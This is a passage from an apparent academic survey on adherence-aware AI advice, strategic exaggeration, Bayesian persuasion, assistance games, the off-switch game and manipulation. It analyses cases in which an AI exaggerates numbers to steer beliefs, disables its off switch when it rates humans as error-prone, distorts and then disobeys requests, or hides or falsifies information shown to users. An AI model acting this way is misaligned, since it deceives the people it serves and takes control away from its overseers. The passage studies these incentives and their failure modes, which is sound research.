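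This caution can lead to a worse result when adherence is high. If adherence in the medicine example could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, the rule selects plan B, which guarantees at least 2.4. But if adherence turns out to be 0.9, plan B yields 3.6, while plan A would have yielded 7.2. A doctor who thought 0.6 and 0.9 equally likely, and cared about the average, would choose plan A, which averages 4.2 compared with 3.0 for plan B.

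The calculation so far assumes that a patient who took the first step is no more likely than anyone else to take the second. Suppose 60% of patients follow everything they are told and 40% follow nothing. Average adherence is still 0.6, but nobody stops midway, so plan A is worth 6 and plan B only 2.4. A doctor who knew the average but assumed independent lapses would recommend plan B, the wrong one. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that their solution holds when people lapse independently from one moment to the next, and also when lapses happen wherever they do the most harm. They leave open the case in which chance determines once and for all who complies.

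Other researchers have tried to learn the adherence level while giving advice. In *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023), the algorithm estimates adherence as the fraction of its recommendations that the person carried out. The estimate converges to the true value if adherence never changes and the algorithm already knows the person's habits. When a recommendation matches the person's habit, the count is uninformative because the person might have done the same thing without the advice.

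Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, let adherence vary with the situation and the advice. Their algorithm starts by assuming full adherence and lowers its estimates as people decline its suggestions. Each piece of advice carries a fixed penalty, so the algorithm gives advice only where the expected improvement exceeds the penalty. It therefore gives little advice to experts who are already doing well or to poor performers who would ignore it.

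Chen and colleagues state that their system does not try to change the person's own policy, which is easier to promise when the adherence level is fixed. In *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026), workers who trust the system more are more likely to obey a message such as "seek shade for 10 minutes". In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), too many recommendations can tire patients and make them less likely to follow later ones, while success can make them more likely to.

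If adherence depends on the advice given, the objective creates an incentive to influence adherence. In the medicine example, raising adherence from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the best available result from 2.4 to 7.2, so a system that plans ahead gains by raising it. The system might do this by explaining its reasons, starting with easy requests, or overstating its confidence, and the calculation does not favour the honest methods. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also warn that any specific rule for how trust evolves could itself be misspecified, because people ignore advice for many reasons.

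Assuming that people either follow advice or revert to habit is a simplification. A driver whose car recommends a certain acceleration will often do something in between. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore assigns a probability to every action the person might take after each recommendation. When the advice is a number and people predictably go only part of the way towards it, an adviser can get them to the intended value by recommending a number beyond it.

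### Exaggerating to offset doubt

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, analyse an adviser who does exactly this. The listener begins with an estimate of their own, called a prior, and then takes a weighted average of the prior and the advice. If m is the prior, s is the number the adviser states and w is the listener's trust in the adviser, the listener ends up at

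(m + ws) / (1 + w)

A trust of 1 means that the listener gives the advice and the prior equal weight. A trust of 3 means that the advice counts three times as much. To bring the listener to a target T, the adviser should say

s = T + (T − m)/w

The last term is the exaggeration. It grows with the distance between the prior and the target, and it shrinks as trust rises.

Suppose the true value is 100, the listener's prior is 60 and trust is 1. If the adviser honestly says 100, the listener's estimate will be 80. To bring the estimate to 100, the adviser would have to say 140.

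However, the adviser has to know how much the listener trusts them. If trust is really 3, a listener who hears the exaggerated figure of 140 estimates 120, an error of 20. Honest advice would have led them to estimate 90, an error of 10.

| True trust (adviser assumes 1) | Listener's estimate after hearing 100 | Listener's estimate after hearing 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73 | 87 |
| 1 | 80 | 100 |
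| 2 | 87 | 113 |
| 3 | 90 | 120 |

If the listener's real trust is k times what the adviser assumed, the error after exaggeration is |k − 1| times the error after honest advice. Exaggeration therefore does better whenever k is below 2, including every case where the listener trusts the adviser less than expected. Above 2, honest advice does better, and exaggeration does the most harm to the listeners who trust the adviser most.

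Liu and Sinchaisri's main interest is in listeners who may also ask a personal AI assistant for a second opinion. The adviser can predict what the assistant will say, for example by putting the same question to it, but doesn't know whether the listener will consult it. If the assistant's answer is o and the listener consults it with probability p, the best number to state becomes

s = T + (T − m)/w + Δ(T − o)

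where

Δ = (1 + 1/w) × pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

and t is the listener's trust in the assistant divided by 1 + w. The new term pushes the advice away from the assistant's answer.

Suppose the assistant in the earlier example answers 80, and the listener trusts the assistant and the adviser equally. If the listener is certain to consult the assistant, Δ is 1 and the adviser should say 160, because the average of 60, 160 and 80 is 100. If the chance of consultation is one half, the adviser should say about 146. The listener's estimate is then about 103 without consulting the assistant and about 95 after consulting it. No single number from the adviser produces 100 in both cases, so some error remains even when the adviser knows everything except whether the listener will consult the assistant.

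Liu and Sinchaisri note that the target in these formulas may be an institution's own objective rather than the truth. A seller who wants the listener to value something at 130 when it is worth 100 would use the same formula and say 200. A penalty on exaggeration would restrain both this seller and an adviser who wants the listener to reach the truth. In an extension, the adviser is penalized for departing from a reference number, and the best advice moves towards that number. If the reference is the truth and the penalty is suitable, the adviser in the first example would say 120 instead of 140, and the listener would end up at 90.

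### An experiment with a fixed correction

Liu and Sinchaisri studied how people combine several pieces of advice by having 69 participants play an online game as part of a university course assignment. Each player acted as a city manager and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. Players made a first forecast, saw advice, and then made a final forecast. The researchers wrote the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from the city's "enterprise AI", a personal AI or a human expert.

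When players saw both AI recommendations, their final forecasts fitted a weighted average of their own first forecast (0.35), the enterprise AI's recommendation (0.37) and the personal AI's (0.28). Such averages can hide large differences between people, and some of these appeared in a part of the game where players had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice. Over the two rounds with the shortest codes, 28 players never got the advice, 12 got it once and 29 got it twice. If everyone had been equally likely to get it, the numbers would have been about 17, 34 and 18. Many players seem to have been habitual users or habitual non-users.

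The last part of the game tested a simple correction. The researchers gave the enterprise AI an error equal in size to the personal AI's but in the opposite direction, and did not tell players. If the true answer was 500 and the personal AI's number was 460, the enterprise AI's was 540. A player who averaged the two numbers and ignored their own first forecast would have been exactly right.

Players' final forecasts were off by 24.9 on average with the correction and by 30.3 without it. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 15.4 points better to 4.5 points worse, so the experiment does not establish that the correction helped. It does show that most of the error remained. The main reason is probably that players kept using their first forecasts. A player with the average weights whose first forecast was 440 would settle on about 483 after seeing 460 and 540, still 17 below the true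 value of 500. An adviser who knew the weights would have had to say 587 to bring this player to 500.

The test favoured the correction in one respect, because the researchers calculated it from the true answer, and a real adviser would have only an estimate. But they did not try the full formula, which also corrects for the listener's prior and might have done better. The game was also too short, and gave players too little information, to show what they would do once they realised that the enterprise AI was deliberately distorting its numbers.

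### Listeners who see through the adviser

The listener in Liu and Sinchaisri's model takes every number at face value, without considering why the adviser chose it. Economists have more often studied listeners who know what the adviser wants and allow for it. The classic model is in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). It describes what economists call cheap talk, in which messages don't directly reduce the sender's payoff and nobody can verify them.

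*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard version. The sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to choose an action equal to that number, while the sender wants the action to be higher than the number by a fixed amount b, the bias. Each has a loss equal to the square of the distance between the chosen action and the action they want.

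Exact reports cannot stay credible in this game. If the listener believed them, the sender would add b to every number. A listener who knew this would subtract b, and the sender would then want to add more. Adding a constant gains the sender nothing once the listener expects it, but when Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the sender, the models mostly added a constant.

The sender can still communicate vaguely, by reporting only which of several intervals contains the number. The listener then chooses the middle of that interval. For this to be stable, a sender whose number lies on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages. With squared losses, this condition makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it.

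When the bias b is 0.12, each interval must be 0.48 longer than the last. Only two fit between 0 and 1, with lengths of 0.26 and 0.74. The sender can say "low" for the bottom 26% and "high" for the other 74%, and the listener responds with 0.13 or 0.63. A sender at the boundary of 0.26 would like an action of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from each response. A third message would be impossible because senders would misuse it. With a smaller bias of 0.01, the sender can use up to seven messages, and with a bias of 0.25 or more, the sender can convey nothing.

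The sender's freedom to exaggerate leaves both sender and listener worse off when the listener knows about it. With two messages and a bias of 0.12, the sender's average loss is about 0.050 and the listener's about 0.035. If the sender could guarantee honest reports, the sender's loss would be 0.014 and the listener's zero.

Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such interval equilibria exist and published a correct one, so the theorem stands. However, according to the review of experiments in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), human senders reveal more than the theory predicts, and listeners sometimes believe biased messages too readily and sometimes discount them too heavily. Real listeners therefore seem to fall somewhere between taking numbers at face value and decoding them perfectly, so an adviser cannot assume either.

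*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that an adviser can steer even a perfectly rational listener without saying anything false. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the kind of investigation and is legally required to report the result fully and honestly.

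Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for all 30, and also for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the result points to guilt, the chance of guilt is 50%, and the judge convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

The judge gains nothing from this information. Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone and be right 70 times. With the prosecutor's investigation, the judge is still right 70 times, correctly convicting 30 defendants and correctly acquitting 40. A fully informative investigation would have allowed 100 correct verdicts. Requiring every statement to be true would not have prevented this, because the prosecutor influences the judge by choosing what to find out.

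Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that an adviser can always replace such a scheme with a recommended action that the listener will follow every time, which is an adherence level of 100%. The listener follows it because the adviser has arranged the information so that the listener never gains by disobeying.

The result depends on the prosecutor committing to an investigation beforehand and being unable to alter or hide what it finds. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is the better model of AI advisers, since an AI system speaks after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders have verified. A company that let independent auditors check its system's rule for giving advice would come closer to the prosecutor's position. Listeners could then trust each message, but they would still need to ask who chose the rule and why.

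### Advising a different action and misstating a fact

A doctor who recommends plan B because patients rarely finish plan A says nothing false if "I recommend B" means that B is likely to turn out better for this patient. But the advice misleads a patient who takes it to mean that B is better even for someone who would finish A. The doctor can prevent this by adding that A works better for people who complete it, but that many do not. Some patients would then choose A and finish it, though the doctor could not have identified them from the average completion rate. An adviser who says 140 when the truth is 100 cannot disclose the adjustment without undoing its effect.

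The best argument for misstating the number is that it can leave the listener with a more accurate belief. Honest advice left the listener at 80, and the exaggeration brought them to 100. *Truth and Deception* (2026) separates the cost of lying from the cost of deceiving, and here the adviser lies without deceiving, since the false statement produces the correct belief. In one version of the model in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020), the speaker bears a lying cost only if the listener trusted the lie and was worse off as a result. By that standard, the adviser who says 140 has done nothing wrong when the listener lands on 100. Exaggeration also tolerates fairly large errors in the adviser's estimate of trust, because it beats honesty until real trust is more than double the assumed level.

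However, exaggeration removes the listener's protection from the adviser's errors. Suppose the adviser believes the true value is 100 but it is really 80. An honest statement leads the listener to believe 80, which is correct because their doubts happened to be justified, while an exaggerated one leads them to believe 100. A listener's prior often contains knowledge the adviser lacks, and the formula cancels it entirely.

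Advice also tends to reach more than one person. A listener whose prior was 100 would have stayed there after honest advice, but hearing 140 moves them to 120. Anyone who later finds the number in a record, without knowing whom it was meant for, will be misled by 40. AI systems that tailor each answer could avoid some of these errors, but they would need an accurate estimate of every user's prior and trust, and two users who compared answers would discover the tailoring.

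After that, listeners would start to allow for exaggeration. They also could not tell an adviser who aims at the truth from one who aims at a sale, because both use the same formula. *Private Languages* (2026) reports the economist Navin Kartik's finding that costs on lying can make communication more informative. This gives even well-meaning advisers a reason to accept a rule against false statements.

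The case for misstatement is therefore strongest when the adviser is clearly better informed and is addressing a single listener whose prior and trust the adviser knows. Even then, the adviser could try to earn more trust instead. If a record of accurate forecasts raised the listener's trust from 1 to 4, an honest statement of 100 would bring the listener's estimate to 92. Exaggeration would in theory bring it to 100, but only if the listener never found out.

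## Assistance games and their assumptions about the human

An adviser who knows how much to exaggerate can use that knowledge to lead a listener to the truth or to sell them something. One way to keep a machine from doing the latter is to give it no goal except the person's own. In an assistance game, a human and a machine receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The machine has to infer this, mainly from what the human does.

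### A shared goal that only one player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definition of an assistance game. The game is a Markov decision process with two players. Besides the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, it has a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. At the start, θ is drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. At every step both players act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

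The machine gains from learning θ, so it treats the human's actions as evidence about θ, and the human gains from making those actions informative. Both the teaching and the learning follow from the shared reward, so nobody has to program them separately.

In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A person with θ = 0.52 who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot would learn only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate of θ would be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to this person. If the person instead gives up 0.04 by making one of each, the robot infers that they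 value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 3.2.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method that the paper's title refers to, infers what people want by assuming that they do a task as well as possible and ignore the machine. The office-supplies example shows why people might not behave that way. How the machine should interpret an action depends on whether the person is teaching, so it needs a response model here too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of policies that the players could agree on before the human learns θ. They acknowledge that a real system would also have to deal with coordination problems, because its users have agreed on nothing in advance.

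*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to compute such pairs, which also lets developers drop the assumption that the human is rational. They must then replace it with another description of human choice, which can also be wrong.

A shared goal seems to remove the motive for manipulation. Unlike a recommender rewarded for clicks, a machine in an assistance game gains nothing from a click that the person doesn't value. It cannot make its task easier by changing what counts as success, because θ is fixed (real preferences can change, which raises a separate formal problem). Misleading people also tends to make their choices worse and their actions less informative.

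The machine still has an influence incentive, because it scores higher whenever it changes what people do in a way that serves θ. Similarly, the adviser who said 140 was trying to give the listener an accurate belief. The shared goal removes only the incentive to influence people against their interests. Whether the influence helps them depends on the machine's estimate of θ and on its response model.

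### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine of this kind would let a person switch it off. The machine has an action in mind, and the human knows how much that action is worth to them, but the machine doesn't. It can act at once and bypass the human, which might mean disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

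Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. Acting alone yields 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 on average. If the machine waits for a faultless human, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting yields 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting yields

0.7 × (1 − q) × 2 − 0.3 × q × 2 = 1.4 − 2q

| Human's error rate q | Value of waiting | Value of acting alone | Better choice |
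|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Equal |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Act alone |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Act alone |

Waiting is better than acting only while q is below 0.3, which is also the chance that the action is bad. The two thresholds match because, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the action is more likely good than bad, the machine should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the machine would be if it went ahead. A machine that was 99% sure of its action would wait only for a human who erred less than 1% of the time.

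Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad. If the machine is certain of the action's value, waiting is best only if the human never errs. They don't think deference is always desirable. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

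The machine acts on its estimate of q, which may be wrong. If the human errs 10% of the time but the machine estimates 40%, it acts alone and earns 0.8 instead of 1.2. It also carries out every harmful action, although the human would have stopped nine out of ten of them. If the true rate is 40% and the machine estimates 10%, it waits and earns 0.6 instead of 0.8, which is a smaller loss. Underrating the human is also harder to correct, because a machine that always acts alone doesn't see the human decisions that might change its estimate.

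Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Such a human allows an action of value U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 2.36, the human errs 30% of the time when the action is worth ±2, but only about once in 5,000 decisions when it is worth ±20. This might describe someone who is careless about small matters. It doesn't describe a toddler, or an operator who has misunderstood what the action would do.

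### Later versions of the game

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs et al., 2017) allows for any pattern of mistakes and any beliefs about the action's value. It models an error-prone human as a rational player who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for them. The human has only two options, so wanting the opposite leads to the same choice as making a mistake.

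Their formula separates two kinds of mistake. If the human stops good actions with probability x and allows bad ones with probability y, waiting in the earlier example is worth 1.4(1 − x) − 0.6y. If the human never stops a good action but allows every bad one, waiting is still worth 0.8, the same as acting alone. But if the human stops more than 43% of good actions, waiting is worse than acting alone even if they also stop every bad one, so the needless shutdowns give the machine a reason to bypass them.

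Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that it is artificial to model a human as wanting the opposite of their own good, and that the machine in the 2017 version never learns anyone's preferences. In their version, the human sends a message before the machine decides. For example, a cook compares pairs of risottos made with different amounts of butter, and sometimes picks the worse one, mostly when the two are almost equally good. The machine uses these comparisons to estimate how much the cook would like a new recipe, then makes the recipe, lets the cook decide, or leaves things as they are.

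The machine must still be uncertain about the human's utility to leave the switch alone, so the main result holds. Benavoli and colleagues also show that the human has no reason to lie in the message. But each further comparison reduces the machine's uncertainty, and therefore its reason to defer. The model also assumes that the human's level of error is common knowledge, which rules out the mistake about q that mattered in the original game.

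### Distorting a request in order to decode it

A machine can share the human's goal, leave the human free to give instructions, and still manipulate them. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example in which a human wants one of three things, all equally likely, and makes a request. Before the request, the machine can take an action that will distort it.

Suppose the three possibilities are shutdown, task A and task B. Shutdown is worth 0, a task the human wants is worth 1, and a task they don't want is worth −1. If the machine leaves the human alone and obeys, it earns 2/3 on average, because two of the three possible requests are for a task.

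Now suppose the distorting act brings the human a small benefit, perhaps by saving time, but also shifts every request. A human who wants shutdown asks for task A, one who wants A asks for B, and one who wants B asks for shutdown. A machine that knows this can reverse the shift and do exactly what the human wanted. The result is slightly better than 2/3, so the machine that maximizes the human's utility distorts the request and then disobeys it.

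But if the distortion actually moves requests one place backward, the machine's correction makes things worse:

| Human wants | Request after a forward shift | Machine does | Request after a backward shift | Machine does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Task A | Shutdown | Task B | Task A |
| Task A | Task B | Task A | Shutdown | Task B |
| Task B | Shutdown | Task B | Task A | Shutdown |

After a backward shift, the human gets an unwanted task in two cases out of three and a needless shutdown in the other. Ignoring the small benefit, the average payoff is −2/3, worse than the 0 from switching the machine off at the start. These payoffs match the figures Carey and Everitt give for honesty and for right and wrong decoding.

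Here the machine depends on a response model only because it distorts the request. If it left the request alone, it would get 2/3 however people react to distortion. By distorting the request, it risks losing all of that if its model is wrong, for a small gain if the model is right.

Carey and Everitt have the machine act on whichever distortion it assigns the higher probability. With the payoffs above, a machine that weighed both possibilities would be more careful. If the distorting act were worth 0.04 to the human, the machine should choose it only if it were more than 97% sure which way the requests would shift. But a machine trained on many similar users might well be that sure and still be wrong about a new one.

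Even when an AI system correctly infers what a human wants from a request it has manipulated, it takes control away from the human. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates a user's request about ending the conversation, then does the opposite of what the user requests, which gives the user what they originally wanted. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would score −1, while shutting down would score 0.

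Carey and Everitt also prove that a machine in an assistance game shuts down when it should if it learns the human's values with certainty, controls its own shutdown, and knows everything the human has observed, and if the human never requests a needless shutdown. They note that such assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

### Hiding information for the person's benefit

In the original assistance game, both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study what happens when they don't. An assistant interferes with observations if it chooses an action that leaves the human less informed than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. "Less informed" means that someone who had the better signal could produce the poorer one by deleting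 or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the true state.

An assistant that knows nothing beyond what the human knows never needs to do this if the human plays optimally. Suppose an assistant installs software, which works half the time, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. If error messages are off, the user should not run the experiment and gets 0. If the assistant turns them on, the user runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues note from earlier work that training on human ratings can instead reward hiding them.

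The assistant may have a reason to hide information when it knows something the user doesn't. In another example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with the user's other software. If it cannot tell the user which ones are compatible, the best it can do is delete the incompatible ones from the list, so that the user picks one that works.

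This counts as interference, because a shorter list contains less information about which versions are available. But a user who knows the assistant's rule can tell from the short list which versions are compatible, which they could not have learned from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that the best result never requires interference if interference is judged by comparing whole policies that the user understands. They also prove that the assistant need not delete anything if it can send messages freely, because it can name the versions that work. They expect the problem to persist in practice because messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

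An assistant might also falsify what people see to learn what they want. Suppose it will later choose many computers for a user, but doesn't know whether the user prefers machines with graphics processors or ordinary ones. The user is now choosing between two ordinary machines. The assistant makes one look like a graphics machine and sees which one the user picks. The user may get the less suitable machine today, but the assistant will choose better in future.

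Letting the assistant send messages doesn't remove this incentive, because the user has the missing information and needs a way to tell the assistant. If both can communicate freely, the best result requires neither falsification nor any special effort to signal through choices. Emmons and colleagues consider whether the assistant could just ask, and reply that it might face many decisions and that constant questions would be a burden. That reply is weak in this example, where one question about processors would be enough.

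Communication may not help when the assistant's reason for withholding information is that the user makes mistakes. Suppose a user chooses between two settings of a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual identifies the better setting and gives its value, while a short summary only identifies the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that people err more often when the options are closer in value, following the same kind of curve as in the off-switch game. With β = 1, a user with the manual picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average payoff of 3.86. A user with the summary treats the better setting as worth its average value of 4 and picks it 98% of the time, for an average payoff of 3.93.

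The advantage of hiding the details is 0.07, which comes entirely from the assumed curve. The curve implies that a user who has read in the manual which setting is better will still choose the worse one in 27% of low-stakes cases. For a user who followed the instructions, the manual and the summary would both yield 4. An assistant that relied on the curve would withhold information from that user for no benefit.

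Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopping problem in which each of five products had two qualities. The user could see one quality of every product, and the assistant could see the other quality of some products and hide any product it chose. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the assistant had no information of its own, hiding products only did harm, but hiding became more useful as the assistant knew more. When the user chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and in effect made the choice itself, even though it knew less about the products than the user did. The simulated users and their mistakes followed the formula, so the simulation doesn't show how often real assistants would gain by hiding things. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it.

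### What behaviour cannot reveal

The machine in these games cannot learn how people err just by observing them, however long it does so, without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

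For example, someone who orders coffee every morning may like coffee and choose well, hate coffee and always choose what they like least, or have no preferences and order out of habit. All three descriptions predict the same orders, in every café and at every price, so further observation cannot show which is correct.

The same ambiguity affects the off switch. Suppose a machine has a long record of which proposals a person allowed and which they stopped, and the person appears to be right nine times in ten. In the earlier example, waiting for this person is worth 1.2. But the record fits equally well with someone who has exactly the opposite preferences and is wrong nine times in ten, in which case waiting would be worth −1.2.

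Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the wants and the planner barely lengthens the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish the original description from the reversed one. Some absurd descriptions are also among the simplest, such as one in which people want exactly whatever they do.

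A realistic description is probably much longer, because it must include the strength of each bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description would have to include the size of this effect for each person and each product. This part of their argument is a conjecture, and their proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a reward function take little code.

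No developer would seriously consider the mirror-image person, so the practical danger lies in less extreme errors, such as the common assumption that people's mistakes are random. If someone intends to go to bed early but stays up every night, a machine that makes this assumption will conclude that the person prefers to stay up, and more nights of data will make it more confident. To avoid this, developers have to supply what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Humans seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

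### Algorithms with guarantees

For years, algorithms for assistance games worked well in tests but lacked proofs. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides proofs for a repeated game. In each round, the human sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and then both receive the same reward. The benchmark is the total reward from the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight.

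Over many rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms achieve on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benchmark. If the best pair would have averaged 0.8 per round, the guaranteed average approaches 0.51. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that level grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the players agree in advance on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

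The guarantee requires the human to compute a joint plan for both players in every round from all of the human's own past preferences, carry out the human half, and change plans rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant's task is much less demanding, since it needs to know only its own options and the rewards it receives. But the guarantee assumes those are the true rewards, while a deployed system would usually have to rely on ratings or clicks.

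The human's preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. The guarantee therefore does not cover an assistant that changes what its user wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what any algorithm can achieve when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, obtain a stronger result for a narrower class of games. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. Shape 1 needs both blocks at the side, while Shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

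Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that the person wants shape 2, but the person wants shape 1 and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is ignoring it calculates that someone building shape 2 would also start at the side half the time. The probability it assigns to shape 1 therefore rises only from 20% to 33%, so it puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. The person could not have prevented this, because starting on top would have led the robot to rule out shape 1.

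A robot that expects the person to be teaching instead concludes from a block at the side that the person wants shape 1, because someone who wanted shape 2 could have made that clear by starting on top, without losing any reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever every goal has its own signal and sending that signal doesn't reduce the reward. The proof assumes a fully rational human who chooses actions to teach.

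The payoffs in their example can also show what happens when this assumption fails:

| | Robot assumes the person ignores it | Robot assumes the person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Person is teaching | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Person just builds | 1.6 | 1.2 |

These figures are averages over a population in which 20% of people want shape 1 and 80% want shape 2. The robot that expects teaching does better by 0.4 when the person is teaching. It does worse by 0.4 when the person is not, because half of the people who want shape 2 start at the side without intending it as a signal.

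Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this criticism that even when the model is inaccurate, a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. This is true in the example, since people can always get whichever shape they want from this robot once they know how it interprets their actions. Whether the reply succeeds depends on whether users learn this, and the paper's tests cannot show that because they had no human subjects.

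### Wider uncertainty and firmer rules

If a wrong model of the human causes these failures, a machine might do better by considering many models. Armstrong and Mindermann favour a similar approach in some settings, because a machine with one wrong model can make disastrous decisions with great confidence. They hope that a few weak assumptions and enough data will suffice. They mention one early attempt in which the learned planner starts close to rational and then adapts to a person's systematic errors.

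Wider uncertainty would help in the decoding example, where a machine that allowed for distortion in both directions would leave the request alone. It helps less with the off switch. The value of waiting, 1.4 − 2q, is linear in q, so for a single decision only the machine's average estimate of q matters. A machine that thinks 10% and 50% equally likely has an average estimate of 30% and gains nothing by waiting. One that gave equal weight to a person and their mirror image would expect 0 from waiting, acting alone or switching itself off, so it would have no reason to defer. Uncertainty about what people want therefore encourages deference only if the machine also assumes that people are usually right about what they want.

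A machine that expects many decisions has another reason to wait, because it can learn how reliable the person is. But to learn this, it would have to find out later which actions were good, and it cannot do that from the person's choices alone.

Carey and Everitt propose imposing three rules on the machine instead of relying on the shared goal to produce good behaviour. The machine must obey every request to shut down, make sure the human requests shutdown whenever it is needed, and keep itself in a state where shutting down does no harm. They prove that a machine that satisfies all three never leaves the human worse off on average than the neutral level of 0. In the decoding example, the honest policy satisfies them and still earns 2/3.

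"Needed" and "harm" both refer to what the human truly values. A developer who could specify those values could tell the machine to maximize them and would have little need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest partial substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

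## When influence counts as manipulation

Carey and Everitt's three rules concern a machine's off switch. A rule against manipulation would be harder to write, because almost every AI system that deals with people influences them, and developers build some systems for that purpose. Software that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises would be useless if it left the student's beliefs unchanged. Carroll and colleagues found four criteria in earlier definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Researchers disagree about which of these a definition needs, and each one leads to the wrong classification in some cases.

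### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

A system has an incentive for a behaviour that raises its reward, or lowers its loss, during training. The flood service, for example, had an incentive to exaggerate. Analysts can look for incentives by mapping what a system's outputs affect and which of those effects its developers reward. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may have had too little data or training to learn the rewarded behaviour. Checking for incentives can also miss manipulation that a system learned by imitation. A language model trained to predict the next word isn't rewarded for changing a reader's mind, yet it can write a manipulative letter because its training text contains many of them. Carroll and colleagues therefore advise looking at the whole training setup, including the data, not only the objective.

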